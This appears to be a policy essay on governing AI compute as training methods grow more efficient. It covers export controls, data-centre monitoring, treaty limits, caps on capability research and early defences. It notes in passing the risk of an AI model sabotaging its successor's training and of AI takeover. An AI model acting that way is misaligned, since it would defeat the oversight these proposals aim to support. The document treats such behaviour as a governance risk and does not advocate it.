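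Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or human staff. In Tadepalli's model, it can if AI takes over more research tasks and becomes more efficient quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. Each doubling of total research effort made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the doubling needed to sustain the acceleration. Knowing the rate of efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute about bottlenecks.

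### Chip controls

A country with fewer chips takes longer to train a given model, but better methods reduce that time. If finding those methods takes little compute, the country's own researchers can do so. Barnett thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states already have enough hardware for the kind of experiments in the catalogue. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for its V3 model, though that count may be too high because companies tend to cite their own work.

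Export controls have a larger effect if the value of the best methods is visible only in large experiments, because the controls make those methods harder to recognise. They would also limit how many AI systems a country could run as researchers. Neither effect lets the United States stop a Chinese developer from reaching an ability that American models already have.

### Monitoring data centres and treaties with fixed limits

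International agreements could limit training directly, but inspectors would need a way to see who is training what. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 technical mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Software can already identify AI training with 95% accuracy from a data centre's power and network use, if the operator cooperates. Nobody has shown that this works against an operator who disguises the activity, and spreading a training run across several providers makes detection less accurate.

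Chips that count their own operations would be harder to fool. Ansari cites an estimate that they need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years to become common enough. Even the faster schedule takes five and a half years. If efficiency triples every year over that time, an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train will take about 2.4 × 10^23, less than was used to train GPT-3.

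In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips with a global chip register, licences and export controls. They accept that better methods would make any fixed limit outdated, so their plan includes an expert panel that could lower the limit whenever a model reached a known level of ability with less compute than before.

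Lowering the compute limit lets it keep up with better methods, but each reduction makes inspection harder. At the speeds assumed earlier, a hundred chips can do 10^24 operations in nine and a half months, so inspectors enforcing a limit at that level would have to find groups of chips small enough to fit in an ordinary office building. The panel would also learn about a method that needs less compute only after someone had used it, perhaps outside the treaty.

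### Plan A and Anthropic's training runs

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* proposes a broader international agreement called Plan A. According to backslashN, the plan treats publishing new training methods as safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Development would then have to advance fast enough to stay ahead of unmonitored compute.

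Anthropic's disclosure makes that condition harder to meet. Suppose inspectors miss a group with 1,000 H100 chips, which can do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. If published methods triple efficiency annually, in less than two years the group could start training a model that would take 10^26 FLOP today. A commenter replying to backslashN concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so the pause could not last as long.

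Vladimir Nesov's reply in the same thread is more cautious. He notes that the outcome depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, reproducing it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Both figures are guesses, and the compute needed would keep falling. If Nesov is right, inspectors would therefore gain perhaps two or three more years rather than a lasting solution.

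Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that the plan would also build up a dangerous overhang. Researchers would have to publish their methods, and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use, so anyone who broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once. Total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or about a day if it collapsed in 2040.

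Large clusters are still worth watching, because the leading companies use them for research, training and running millions of copies of their models. Inspectors who watch only those clusters can follow the companies that make the discoveries, but will eventually miss groups that copy those discoveries.

### Limiting the compute that companies spend on research

The AI Futures Project's compute-reallocation plan focuses on the leading companies. Larsen and Dean would have each company keep a record of every computing job, with the chips and hours it used. AI tools and staff would then sort the jobs by whether they helped make models more capable, and an independent auditor would check the totals before the company published them. Capability research would include experiments, preparing training data, training itself, running AI models to assist with any of these, and work that improved both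 safety and capability.

The company would then move compute from capability research to customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap would gain about a year, and simple arithmetic supports this. If a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research today and its total compute grows fourfold a year, 15% of the total will equal today's research compute after about 12 and a half months. A fixed percentage cap therefore delays growth in research compute but doesn't stop it.

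The plan does not depend on how much compute any single model needs, so it would still work if dangerous models needed only 10^25 FLOP. It would also work fairly well if AI labour can replace experiments. As the table of elasticities shows, human researchers could then partly make up for the lost compute. But AI researchers run on the same restricted compute, so once they do nearly all the work, the cut would reduce both labour and experiments to 23% of their former level.

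Auditors would have the most trouble with definitions. A company might describe capability work as safety research, or learn useful lessons from serving customers. The cap would also not restrict researchers elsewhere who needed only a few chips. Larsen and Dean say the plan by itself is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on Plan A or on Plan S, MIRI's proposed treaty.

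### Protecting methods, limiting research and preparing defences

When training takes little compute, the instructions for training a good model become more valuable to a thief. Leading developers publish few of their methods, and Pilz and colleagues expected new methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. Companies could restrict access further, but secrecy would make it harder for outside scientists to check their safety work and would help the leaders keep out competitors. It also conflicts with Plan A's requirement to publish. Companies cannot make a public method secret again, and secrecy works less well if outsiders can rediscover the method with a few chips.

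Governments could restrict research directly. The AI Futures Project suggests automating research only with older models, which would also delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training. IFP, an American policy institute, proposes restricting particular kinds of automated research only after they cross a danger threshold, then encouraging companies to move the compute and staff to safety, society's defences or wider use of AI. It warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and cures for disease.

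Tadepalli suggests slowing gains in efficiency before gains in capability, because efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck on an intelligence explosion. At the central estimate, reducing the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. But the 95% interval for these returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and any value above 1 allows an explosion. Unless regulators can measure the returns more precisely than that, they can't know whether a 6% reduction is unnecessary or far too small.

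Rules on efficiency research would also be intrusive. To prevent experiments that need only eight chips, inspectors would have to watch universities and start-ups as well as the largest companies. Barnett thinks that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow progress in methods, and that governments would need other legal restrictions too. Those restrictions would affect many researchers whose work posed little danger.

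Governments can build defences without finding every small developer, but they need to finish them before dangerous abilities spread. If efficiency triples each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can reproduce the leader's model about two years later. If it grows 16-fold each year, the gap shrinks to ten months. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the most advanced models during that gap to find and repair weaknesses that weaker models could later exploit. That would help less in biology, where even an excellent protein model might not quickly find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. For abilities like that, governments would have to start building defences before the first model had them, and accept spending some money on dangers that never arrived.
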